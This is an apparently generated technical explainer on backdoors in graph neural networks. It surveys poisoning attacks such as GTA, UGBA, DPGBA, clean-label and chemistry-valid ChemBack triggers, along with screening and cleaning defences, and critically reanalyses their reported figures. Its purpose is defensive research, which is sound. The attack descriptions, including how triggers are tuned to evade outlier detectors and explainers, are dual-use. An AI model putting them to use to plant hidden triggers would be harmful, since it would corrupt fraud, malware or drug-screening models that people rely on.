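# Detecting Poisoned Training Graphs and Removing Backdoors from Trained Graph Models

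## How graph backdoors work and where a defender can act

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges linking some of them. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and in a payment network the nodes can be transactions and the edges can be the money that moves between them. Fraud detection, malware analysis and drug discovery use GNNs, which gives some people a motive to attack them.

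A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. It then outputs the class the attacker wants, called the target label. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a drug-screening model that classifies ordinary molecules correctly but classifies a poisonous compound as benign when its graph contains a certain small triangle of nodes.

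A defender can screen the training data by flagging suspect graphs and leaving them out, or clean a trained model by changing its weights until the trigger stops working. Which of these is possible depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor and what the defender can access.

### Graphs and message passing

Every node carries a list of numbers, its features. For an atom these might encode the element. A GNN turns features into a prediction by message passing: in each round the network recomputes every node's vector from that node's current vector and those of its neighbours. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, write one round as

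$$Z^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}(A, Z^{(k-1)}; \theta^{(k)})$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. $Z^{(k)}$ holds the node vectors after round $k$, $Z^{(0)}$ holds the original features, and $\theta^{(k)}$ holds the trainable weights.

Ethanol without its hydrogens, for example, is a chain of three atoms: carbon, carbon, oxygen. After one round, the middle carbon's vector reflects both neighbours, but the end carbon's vector contains nothing from the oxygen, which is two edges away, until the second round. After $K$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $K$ edges and nothing beyond, so a trigger can affect only the vectors of nodes within $K$ edges of it.

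The next step depends on the task. In graph classification, a readout function combines the final node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, for instance by adding them up, and a classifier uses that vector to label the graph. The AIDS dataset, often used to test backdoor defences, is a graph classification dataset of 2,000 molecules with about 16 atoms each, and the model must separate active compounds from inactive ones. One of the defence papers below mistakenly describes AIDS as a set of patient records. In node classification, there is usually one large graph, and the model labels each node from its own vector.

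The same raw data can be used for node classification or graph classification. Xi and colleagues treat Bitcoin as one network of 5,664 transactions and classify the nodes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, extract 658 small graphs, each containing a transaction and its immediate partners, and classify each graph. The choice of task affects how a defender can remove poisoned data. A defender can drop a poisoned molecule from the training set because it is a separate graph. But a poisoned node sits in the same network as the clean ones, so removing the poison means deleting nodes, cutting edges or discarding labels in a graph the defender wants to keep.

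### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Let $F_c$ be a model trained on clean data and $F_b$ its backdoored counterpart. Let $G$ be any clean graph, $g$ the trigger, $m(G, g)$ the graph with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ the target label. The attacker has two aims:

$$F_b(G) = F_c(G)$$

$$F_b(m(G, g)) = y_t$$

A backdoored model that satisfies the equation for clean graphs performs normally on ordinary data, so a defender who tests it only on such data won't notice the backdoor. The equation for triggered graphs describes the attacker's goal. For node classification, the same two conditions apply to a node and its surroundings instead of a whole graph.

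In the usual attack, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the training graphs (the poisoning rate) and changes their labels to the target label. Training then minimises the error over clean and poisoned graphs together. Apart from the trigger, the poisoned graphs look like members of other classes, so the easiest way for the model to fit their labels is to associate the trigger with the target label. This barely affects the error on clean graphs because they lack the trigger.

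Two numbers track the two aims. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that the model assigns to } y_t}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

The count should include only inputs whose true class is not $y_t$, since otherwise correct predictions would count as successful attacks. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues (2020) poisoned 5% of the training graphs for a model that detects fake Twitter accounts, using a trigger a fifth the size of the average graph. Accuracy on clean graphs fell from 71% to 69%. The ASR was 82%, so the model classified about four in five fake accounts as genuine once they carried the trigger. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the clean model and "backdoor accuracy" for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs,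 while other papers report only the drop between the two.

Even a clean model has an ASR above zero, because any classifier makes mistakes and some land on the target label by chance. On the Bitcoin graphs, a clean model put 40% of the other class into the target class without triggers and 51% with triggers added to the test graphs. The full attack reached 78%. So a defence that leaves an ASR of 40% on this dataset may have removed the backdoor completely, while the same 40% would be a failure on a dataset with few natural errors. A real defender normally cannot compute the ASR, because doing so requires the trigger, which researchers have from building the attack.

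### The attacks that defences have to face

The same few attacks recur in tests of defences. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cleaning trained models, refers to four of them by short names, and all four target graph classification in that paper.

Sub-BA, the attack from the Twitter experiment, uses a randomly generated subgraph as its trigger and replaces the connections among randomly chosen nodes with it. Generating a new subgraph for each poisoned graph worked almost as well as reusing a fixed one (81% versus 82% ASR on Twitter), so a defender could not rely on searching for exact copies of a repeated pattern.

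GTA, the attack of Xi and colleagues, trains a generator that tailors the trigger to each graph. It reached an attack success rate of at least 91% across their graph-classification tests. Its advantage over random triggers is in some doubt, because *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) cites a later comparison by Guan and colleagues in which the two performed similarly.

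Exp-BA uses GNNExplainer, a tool that scores how much each part of a graph contributes to a prediction, to choose where to put the trigger. The original version, from *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021), puts it on the least important nodes, where it least disturbs the parts of the graph that support the original prediction. Putting it on the most important nodes was generally less effective. Yet Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe Exp-BA as placing the trigger on the most important nodes. Downer and colleagues test the low-importance version under the name LIN. Different papers may therefore use "Exp-BA" for different attacks, so readers should check which version each paper tested before comparing results.

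Motif-BA takes its trigger from a dataset's motifs, small connection patterns that recur more often than chance would produce. Zheng and colleagues found that rarer motifs make stronger triggers, presumably because fewer clean training examples contradict the association between the motif and the attacker's target label.

Attacks on node classification attach a few extra nodes to a target node, and newer attacks have been designed to evade the defenses that stopped earlier ones. Connected nodes in real networks tend to resemble each other, but Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that the trigger nodes in earlier attacks often did not resemble the nodes they were attached to. Cutting the 10% of edges with the least similar endpoints reduced GTA's ASR on a large citation network from 94.8% to 1.4%. Their own attack, UGBA, keeps trigger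 nodes similar to the node they attach to. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) then found in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* that UGBA's triggers were still outliers, partly because their feature values were unusually large. They trained a standard outlier detector on the poisoned PubMed network and discarded the 3% of samples it reconstructed worst, which reduced UGBA's ASR from 92.3% to 0%. Their own attack, DPGBA, produces triggers that look like normal data to such detectors.

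Defenders have kept looking for a property that no trigger can avoid. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. The paper's analysis predicts that this similarity will be lower on average for backdoored nodes than for clean ones under any effective attack, whether the trigger is a subgraph or a change to the node's own features. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) introduces Praetorian, a defence that combines correlations inside a trigger with the trigger's influence on the nodes around it, and finds it resilient to various adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Still, a low ASR against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, since a detector that UGBA was not built to evade quickly defeated it, and the DPGBA attack appeared soon after.

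In a clean-label attack, the attacker can't change labels and adds the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class. This is harder because the model can fit those examples from their normal features without using the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, adapted GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to this setting on PubMed and got ASRs of 38%, 71% and 64% with 100 poisoned nodes. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes left the ASRs almost unchanged. Their own attack does better by making the model treat the trigger as important to its prediction, which in principle should also make the trigger stand out more in an explanation of that prediction. For whole graphs, *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses node types that occur naturally in the training data as the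 trigger.

A search for wrong labels cannot catch attacks of this kind. A search for inserted structure is not enough by itself either, because some attacks insert none. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) describes an attack that changes only labels and uses features already in the graph as the trigger. The attack reached an ASR of up to 97% with under 5% of the data poisoned.

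### Two ways a backdoor arrives

Attackers can deliver all of this poison through a dataset. If a company collects training graphs from its users, malicious users can submit poisoned ones, and training on them puts the backdoor into the company's model. In this case the defender at least has the evidence, because the poisoned graphs are somewhere in the training set.

The other route is a model obtained from someone else. In the setting Xi and colleagues study, the attacker alters the weights of a pre-trained GNN without changing its architecture and offers it for reuse. A user adds a classifier and fine-tunes the whole system, training it further on their own task. The attacker does not know which classifier the user will choose or how the fine-tuning will go. With a sample of 1% of the data for the user's task, the attack still reached an ASR of 98% on AIDS. The user's own training data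 can be clean in this case, so screening it would not find the backdoor.

Attackers can also backdoor graph foundation models, which developers pre-train on many kinds of graph for reuse elsewhere. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, consider an attacker who controls pre-training but knows nothing about how the model will be used later. The attack ties the backdoor to weights that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged, so a user cannot assume that routine fine-tuning has removed it.

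An attacker can also combine these routes. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from graphs and text together. The attacker poisons a public graph and tampers with a text encoder, the component that turns text into vectors, before the victim downloads it. The victim trains the graph encoder privately and assigns the labels. A defender who inspects only the graph or only the text encoder misses the other part of the attack.

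### Where a defender can act

Screening examines the training data and produces a list of suspect graphs. The detectors covered here look at how a trained model responds to each graph, often through an explanation of its prediction. Downer and colleagues assume that the defender has both the full training set and some clean graphs for validation. A defender without the training set can't use this kind of defence, as *E-SAGE* (2024) points out about an earlier explanation-based detector by Jiang and Li.

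Judging whether a model is backdoored produces a verdict on the model instead of a list of graphs, and the defender must then decide whether to discard the model or clean it. Xi and colleagues describe the task as a search for abnormal shortcuts among possible inputs, which is difficult for graphs because their structure is discrete and a tailored trigger differs from one graph to the next. They adapted NeuralCleanse, an image-recognition method that looks for the smallest change able to force a given label, but it struggled to tell clean models from those backdoored with GTA.

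A defender can filter inputs at test time without changing the training data or the weights. The defender can reject suspicious inputs or, as Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose, randomly remove some of their edges. Their method makes many copies of the incoming graph, keeps a random sample of node pairs in each copy, and deletes any edges between the other pairs. The model classifies every copy, and the majority label becomes the prediction. If the trigger is small, most copies contain none of its edges. On Twitter, the method cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 39 percentage points when the trigger was 20% of the average graph's size, but by less than one point when it was 30%.

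Even this test-time defence depended on training. Applying the vote to a backdoored model trained in the ordinary way gave 43% accuracy on clean graphs and an ASR of 97%. Training the model on randomly thinned graphs as well raised accuracy to 69% and lowered the ASR to 35%. Someone who has only a finished model cannot add this training, so they would get the weaker results of the ordinary model.

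The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) sorts defenders into white-box, grey-box and black-box according to how much of the model and its training they can see. For choosing a defence, it is more useful to consider each kind of access separately, because a defender often has one without another.

| What the defender holds | What it permits | What it does not permit by itself |
|---|---|---|
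| Training data | Screening, with the help of a model trained on that data; removing suspect graphs, edges or labels before the next training run | Repairing a model that already exists |
| Model weights | Inspecting the model for signs of a backdoor; explaining individual predictions; cleaning, usually with a clean set | Finding the poisoned graphs in a dataset that the supplier kept |
| A clean set (a small collection of trusted graphs) | Measuring clean accuracy; setting a detector's thresholds; guiding a cleaning method so that normal performance survives | Measuring the ASR, which requires the trigger |
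| The means to retrain | With training data, building a new model after screening, or training on thinned graphs so that the test-time vote works better | Replacing a purchased model whose training data is unavailable |
| Only the inputs and outputs of a running model | Rejecting suspicious inputs; voting over thinned copies | Removing the backdoor, which stays active for any trigger that gets through |

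## Screening a training set for poisoned graphs

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned graphs before training the model they will deploy. Reading through the data rarely helps. People can easily spot a mislabelled image, but they usually cannot tell from a graph's nodes and edges whether its label is right (Jiang and Li, 2022, *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*). Detectors therefore let a model learn the backdoor, then look for the training graphs that the model classifies by the trigger. The usual procedure has five steps.

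1. Train a GNN on the whole suspect dataset, including any poison. The defender uses this model only for detection.
2. Run an explanation method on each training graph to find the explanatory subgraph, the part of the graph that drives the model's prediction.
3. Compute one or more scores from each explanation.
4. Compute the same scores on a clean set and use them to set a threshold.
5. Exclude every training graph whose score crosses the threshold, and train a new model on the rest.

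The scores can expose poisoned graphs only if the detection model has learned the backdoor. In one of Jiang and Li's experiments, a network with 4,611 parameters reached its best clean accuracy while the attack success rate was still low, whereas one with 27,973 parameters learned the trigger about as fast as the normal task. So a defender who uses a very small detection model, or stops training it early, may miss a backdoor that a larger final model would learn.

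This procedure treats each graph as a separate item, whereas RIGBD and Praetorian, two defences for node classification, look for poisoned nodes inside a single large graph.

### How GNNExplainer finds the explanatory subgraph

The best-known explanation tool is GNNExplainer, which the Exp-BA attack also uses to place its triggers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out to find a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Nobody can try every part. A graph with 73 edges, the average in a protein dataset called PROTEINS, has more than $10^{21}$ subsets of edges. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks. These weights form a soft mask. In simplified form, the search solves

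$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big) + \lambda_1 \sum \sigma(M) + \lambda_2 H(\sigma(M))$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $X$ holds the node features, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's original prediction. The matrix $M$ holds one trainable number per edge, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The model's weights stay fixed.

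The first term is small when the masked graph still leads the model to predict $\hat{y}$. The second term penalises large explanations. $H$ is entropy, which is highest for weights near 0.5, so the third term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end, GNNExplainer drops the edges with low weights and keeps the rest as the explanatory subgraph. It can also learn a mask over node features, and Downer and colleagues use a version with a mask over nodes.

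In a poisoned graph, the high weights should fall on the trigger, but Downer and colleagues found that they do so only some of the time. In one example from MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds, the edge mask kept all six trigger edges. In a PROTEINS example, the masks kept a mixture of trigger and clean parts, and in one from the citation dataset DBLP, they left out most of the trigger edges. Two other explanation tools were similarly inconsistent. A defender therefore cannot rely on the explanatory subgraphs to show the trigger, so detectors compute scores from them instead.

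### The explainability score

Jiang and Li's detector, which later papers call ED or ExD, measures how much the prediction depends on the explanatory subgraph. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction for a graph $G$. Let $S$ be the explanatory subgraph and $G \setminus S$ the graph without it. For a single graph, the explainability score (ES) is

$$\text{fidelity} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S)$$

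$$\text{infidelity} = p(G) - p(S)$$

$$\text{ES} = \text{fidelity} - \text{infidelity} = p(S) - p(G \setminus S)$$

Since $p(G)$ cancels, the score is the probability given the explanatory subgraph alone minus the probability given the rest of the graph. Both probabilities are for the class the model predicted from the full graph.

Suppose the model assigns the target label a probability of 0.93 given only the trigger and 0.10 given only the rest of the graph. The score is the difference, 0.83. A clean molecule usually has evidence for its class in several places, so the probability of that class might be 0.60 given only the explanatory subgraph and 0.70 given only the remainder, for a score of −0.10.

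Jiang and Li set the threshold at the highest score in a small clean set. If the set has $n$ graphs and the clean training graphs resemble them, each clean training graph has roughly a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring above the threshold. That gives a false positive rate of about 2% with 50 clean graphs and 5% with 20. The real rate could be higher, because models tend to be more confident about graphs they have trained on. One unusual graph in the clean set can also raise the threshold enough to let many poisoned graphs through.

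Jiang and Li designed this test for graphs arriving at a deployed model, and other researchers later used it to screen training sets. In the original version, the defender deletes the most important edges from a suspicious input and classifies it again. The defender deletes fewer edges when a few dominate in importance, because the trigger is then probably small. On MUTAG, this lowered the ASR from 77% to 5% in one setting. Most of the poisoned graphs the test missed were sparse. Nearly every edge in a sparse graph matters to the prediction, so the trigger's edges do not stand out.

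### Loss on the explanatory subgraph

Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, wanted a detector that needs no clean set. They found that flagging the training graphs with the lowest loss, which measures the model's error on an example, worked badly. The idea came from image models, where loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones early in training. Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training graphs and flagged the 10% with the lowest loss after one pass through the data. Only 29% of the flagged graphs were poisoned in AIDS, and 38% in the protein dataset ENZYMES.

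XGBD widens the gap in two ways. It first trains the detection model with a "trap" loss,

$$L_{\text{trap}} = \text{average of } (\ell - \gamma)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one graph and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. This rewards the model for keeping each loss near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label. Guan and colleagues argue that poisoned graphs escape the trap because the trigger is so easy to learn that their loss falls close to zero anyway.

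XGBD then extracts a small explanatory subgraph, with at most four nodes on MUTAG and AIDS, and adds those nodes' immediate neighbours in case the explanation missed part of the trigger. It runs this fragment through the model and computes the loss against the graph's training label. The loss should be near zero if the fragment contains the trigger, but higher if the graph is clean, because the fragment should then leave out much of the evidence for the label. XGBD flags a graph if the loss is at most 0.00001, which means the model gives the label a probability of at least 99.999% from the fragment alone.

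The fixed threshold removes the need for a clean set, but Guan and colleagues chose it after seeing that the losses on poisoned and clean graphs were far apart in their three datasets. A defender with a different dataset wouldn't know whether the losses are that far apart. In Guan and colleagues' tests on MUTAG, however, accuracy was stable for a wide range of thresholds below 0.01, so the exact value may not matter much.

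Guan and colleagues reported accuracies between 92% and 98%, but with 10% of the graphs poisoned, a detector that flags nothing scores 90%. Their other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is more informative. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned graph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't depend on the share of poisoned graphs, and guessing gives 0.5. XGBD's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, against 0.54 to 0.66 for ED. On the AIDS dataset, however, a method borrowed from image models that simply flags graphs with low loss had a higher AUC than XGBD against two of three attacks and tied on the third.

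The comparison with ED also has a weakness. Guan and colleagues ran ED with GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li's experiments used integrated gradients, a different way of scoring edges. That change could explain some of ED's poor results.

Explaining every training graph can take hours. SubgraphX, the explanation tool that gave XGBD its best overall results, took 23 seconds per AIDS molecule, which comes to about 13 hours for all 2,000 if they are run one after another. PGExplainer would take about 21 minutes, and its results were only slightly worse on average.

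### Seven metrics and a vote

ED and XGBD each rely on one score, so each misses a trigger that leaves its score unchanged. Downer and colleagues compute seven metrics for each graph and flag the graph if enough of them look suspicious. Five come from the explanatory subgraph or the shape of the graph. The other two come from the explainer's loss curve, which tracks the quantity GNNExplainer minimises as it searches for a mask.

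| Metric | Definition | Expected value in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The model's highest class probability when it sees only the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
| Explainability score | A version of ED's score that uses all the class probabilities | Higher |
| Connectivity | The number of original edges between nodes in the explanatory subgraph, divided by the number of those nodes | Higher |
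| Node degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies across the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph node degree variance | The same variation within the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls most | Lower |
| Curvature | One minus the loss at the elbow, after rescaling the curve to run between 0 and 1 | Higher |

The reasoning behind the elbow and curvature is that GNNExplainer can easily find a strong trigger, so its loss should fall early and sharply. Node degree variance is the only metric that does not use the explanation. An inserted trigger adds edges to only a few nodes, which tends to make the number of edges per node less even.

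Downer and colleagues describe connectivity as the proportion of node pairs that share an edge, but their formula divides by the number of nodes instead of the number of pairs. As a result, large explanatory subgraphs can score higher than small ones with the same proportion of linked pairs. Anyone rebuilding the detector has to choose between the two definitions.

Downer and colleagues set the thresholds by computing every metric on 50 clean graphs. The threshold is the 75th percentile of the clean values if poison should raise the metric, and the 25th percentile if poison should lower it. A training graph gets one vote for each metric that crosses its threshold in the suspicious direction, and the defender flags graphs with at least a chosen number of votes.

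The elbow and curvature need an extra step because small triggers can reverse the usual pattern, making the explainer take longer on poisoned graphs than on clean ones. Downer and colleagues replace each value with its distance from the clean average, measured in standard deviations. They say this is meant to ignore the direction of the difference, but their formula keeps the sign.

Each metric's share of the votes varies by dataset. Among graphs with exactly two votes, prediction confidence supplied 26% of the votes on IMDB-MULTI, a set of film actors' networks, but 11% on PROTEINS. Connectivity was the weakest of the seven metrics on PROTEINS and the strongest on IMDB-BINARY, another set of actor networks.

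### How the vote compares with ED and XGBD

Downer and colleagues tested the detector on six datasets: MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP and the two IMDB sets. They report poisoning 20% of the training graphs and varying the model architecture and trigger size. Besides the random, motif and low-importance (LIN) attacks, they included a clean-label attack with random triggers. They also included TRAP, which alters each graph differently and so has no fixed trigger pattern. They intended to test GTA but could not get its code to work.

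Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and correctly ignoring clean graphs earns nothing. These are the average scores for each attack:

| Attack | Seven metrics, best vote count | Seven metrics, two votes | ED's score | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
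| Random trigger | 0.809 (three votes) | 0.786 | 0.537 | 0.608 |
| Clean-label random trigger | 0.828 (one vote) | 0.779 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Motif | 0.744 (one vote) | 0.707 | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| TRAP | 0.790 (two votes) | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 |
| LIN | 0.797 (two votes) | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 |
| Adaptive | 0.723 (two votes) | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.392 |

The column for the best vote count overstates the performance a defender could expect. Downer and colleagues found the best count by comparing F1 scores, which requires knowing which graphs are poisoned. A defender doesn't know that, and the best count ranged from one to three depending on the attack. The column for two votes, the default that Downer and colleagues recommend, is fairer, though they based this recommendation on the same experiments. With two votes, the detector still has a higher average than ED on every attack, and a higher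 average than XGBD as well.

Voting does better on average, but not in every case. The results cover 34 combinations of attack and dataset, leaving out the motif attack on the two IMDB sets because it was too weak there to be worth testing. ED's score alone beats even the best vote count in two combinations, against TRAP on IMDB-BINARY (0.786 to 0.711) and on IMDB-MULTI (0.875 to 0.796). With the count fixed at two, XGBD also beats voting in two others, against random triggers on MUTAG (0.789 to 0.732) and against the adaptive attack on DBLP (0.689 to 0.657). Adding six metrics to ED's score can therefore make detection worse when that score alone separates the graphs well.

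The detector needs few clean graphs. With 20 instead of 50, its average F1 against random triggers fell from 0.786 to 0.76 at two votes.

Downer and colleagues also built the adaptive attack in the table to test their own detector. The attack trains a second network to add trigger edges that GNNExplainer gives little weight. The attacker alternates between improving this network and retraining a stand-in classifier on the poisoned graphs, so that GNNExplainer still gives the edges little weight once the classifier has learned the backdoor. The detector's average F1 at two votes was 0.723 against this attack, compared with 0.786 against random triggers.

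The detector still works against the adaptive attack mainly because of the loss-curve metrics. Among graphs with exactly two votes, the elbow and curvature each supplied 22% of the votes. The attack minimises the weight on the trigger edges but does not directly target how quickly the explainer's loss falls or how uneven the node degrees are. An attacker who also optimised against those metrics might do better, so the 0.723 result does not show how well the detector would work against an attack on all seven metrics.

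### What a score means at a lower poisoning rate

Suppose a training set has 1,600 graphs, of which 80 (5%) are poisoned. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate finds 72 of the poisoned graphs, misses 8, and wrongly flags 76 of the 1,520 clean ones. The table compares this with the same detector on a set where 320 graphs are poisoned.

| | 80 poisoned (5%) | 320 poisoned (20%) |
|---|---|---|
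| Hits | 72 | 288 |
| Misses | 8 | 32 |
| False alarms | 76 | 64 |
| Precision | 48.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy | 94.75% | 94% |
| Accuracy from flagging nothing | 95% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

At 5% poisoning, the detector's accuracy is lower than that of a detector that flags nothing, even though it has found nine tenths of the poison. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide here. F1 is better, but it falls from 0.86 to 0.63 with no change in the detector's ability to tell clean and poisoned graphs apart. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the poisoning rate, then

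$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

As the poisoning rate falls, a larger share of the flagged graphs are clean. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this detector's precision would be 15%. F1 scores measured at 20% poisoning therefore do not apply to a dataset with 5%, and a defender needs the recall and false positive rate separately. Downer and colleagues repeated their tests at 10% poisoning and found similar F1 scores, with the best average for random triggers falling from 0.81 to 0.77, but they did not test lower rates.

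The seven-metric detector's false positive rate may be higher than 5%. On each metric, a quarter of clean graphs cross the detector's threshold. If the metrics were independent, 56% of clean graphs would get at least two votes and 24% would get at least three. The metrics are related, so the real figures will differ. But in the example with 80 poisoned graphs, a false positive rate of 24% would produce about 370 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.28, even with 90% recall. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more poisoned graphs. With thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the detector's best average F1 against random triggers was 0.62.

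Downer and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggest that far more than 20% of the graphs they scored were poisoned. Requiring more votes to flag a graph can only remove flags, and removing a flag lowers accuracy only if the graph is poisoned. Against clean-label attacks, average accuracy fell from 76.2% with one vote to 12.9% with seven, a drop of 63 percentage points, so at least 63% of the scored graphs must have been poisoned. For random triggers, the same calculation gives at least 28%.

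With seven votes the detector caught almost no clean-label poison, so the true share of poisoned graphs was probably close to 87%. Flagging every graph in such a mixture would give an F1 of 0.93, above the detector's 0.828. If the F1 scores come from the same graphs as the accuracies, the clean-label result is no evidence that the detector works. False alarms also barely lower F1 when so few graphs are clean, which favours detectors that flag many graphs, so the vote's lead over ED and XGBD might not hold at 5% poisoning.

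Before relying on a detector, a defender can estimate its false positive rate by running it on clean graphs that played no part in setting the thresholds. Recall is harder to estimate because that requires known poisoned graphs of the kind the attacker used. In the 5% example, excluding the flagged graphs would leave 1,452 graphs, including the 8 poisoned ones the detector missed, and a handful of poisoned graphs is sometimes enough to implant a backdoor.

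### Validity checks on molecules

Molecular datasets allow a check that takes less computation and needs no model or explanation. A molecular record often includes both a graph and a line of text that encodes the same structure. Many attacks add edges without regard to chemistry, which can give an atom more bonds than it can form or leave a graph that no longer matches the text.

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called ChemGuard. The rule admits a record only if standard chemistry software can turn its text into a valid molecule with the same atoms and bonds as the submitted graph.

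Nguyen and colleagues tried to poison 10% of the training records in four datasets with GTA, Motif-BA, UGBA and DPGBA. To help the attacks, they chose chemically valid attachment points and bonds where possible. ChemGuard still let through only 5% to 26% of the poisoned records on average, depending on the attack and dataset. On BACE, a dataset of potential enzyme inhibitors, Motif-BA's attack success rate fell from 83% to 13%.

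Part of that drop comes from applying the rule again at test time, when Nguyen and colleagues count every rejected molecule as a failed attack, so the lower ASR alone doesn't show that the model has learned less of the backdoor. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. On BBBP, a dataset about which compounds enter the brain, ChemGuard admitted only 8% of GTA's poisoned training records, yet the ASR was 54%, which means that at least 54% of the triggered test molecules passed the same check.

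ChemGuard does not stop poisoned molecules that are chemically valid. Nguyen and colleagues built an attack, ChemBack, that attaches realistic molecular fragments and submits only records that pass ChemGuard's rule. ChemGuard accepted all of them, and the attack success rate was between 69% and 99% across the four datasets. Two other chemistry toolkits also accepted every poisoned record in tests on BBBP.

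ChemBack also gives priority to poisoned molecules that resemble clean members of the target class, which helps them get past later defences. On SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, an outlier filter applied after admission left the ASR at 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues dropped the resemblance criterion, the same filter cut the ASR to 39%. They present ChemGuard as a first check to use alongside other defences. It takes little to run and removes carelessly made poison, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it without access to the victim's model.

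## Why a few missed graphs can still implant the backdoor

In the screening example, a detector with 90% recall left 8 poisoned graphs in a training set of 1,452. The poisoned graphs that remain after screening, called the residual poison, make up 0.55% of the set, down from 5% before screening.

The example matches the setup that Zhang and colleagues (2024) used for the AIDS dataset, which has 1,600 training graphs, 80 of them poisoned. They propose a cleaning method called GCleaner and argue that a very small number of missed graphs is enough for a successful attack. Their evidence is that models trained on data filtered by ED or XGBD still had ASRs between 9% and 52%. But they do not report how many poisoned graphs the filters missed, so "very small" could mean 2 graphs or 30.

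### Why so little poison might be enough

Clean graphs of one class differ from each other, and the model has to learn what they have in common. Poisoned graphs, however, all change the model's weights in much the same direction, and few clean graphs counteract that change.

A simplified model shows what this means for the number of poisoned graphs. Suppose the model's score for the target label is

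$$z(G) = s(G) + w\,t(G)$$

Here $s(G)$ is the evidence from the ordinary parts of the graph, $t(G)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight the model gives to the trigger. Let $p(G)$ be the resulting probability of the target label. If training uses batches of $B$ graphs and a learning rate $\eta$, one pass through the data changes $w$ by about

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{\text{poisoned } G} \big(1 - p(G)\big)$$

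Clean graphs have $t(G) = 0$, so they add nothing to the sum, and adding another 10,000 of them would not slow the growth of $w$ per pass. In this model, that growth depends on the number of poisoned graphs, regardless of their share of the data. Having fewer poisoned graphs only slows the growth. With 8 instead of 80, $w$ takes about ten times as many passes to reach the same value.

In real GNNs, however, a trigger usually shares some edges and features with clean graphs, so training on clean graphs slightly counteracts learning the trigger. Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A larger clean set adds steps to each pass and so increases the shrinkage, which makes the share of poisoned graphs matter again. A model could also fit 8 wrongly labelled graphs by memorising other peculiarities of each one instead of learning the trigger,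 but this is harder with 80.

Backdoored models seem to turn the trigger into one dominant feature. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between a model's internal vectors for different graphs, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Adding Sub-BA's random trigger raised the similarity from 0.50 to 0.87 in a backdoored model, but only from 0.37 to 0.42 in a clean one.

It is less clear that the trigger is easier to learn than the real features. Zhang and colleagues state that models learn poisoned data much faster than clean data, but later suggest that models are less likely to learn graph triggers quickly, to explain why a defence borrowed from image models did badly. In Guan and colleagues' early-loss test, most of the graphs with the lowest loss were clean, which fits the second statement better.

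### How the ASR varies with the number of poisoned graphs

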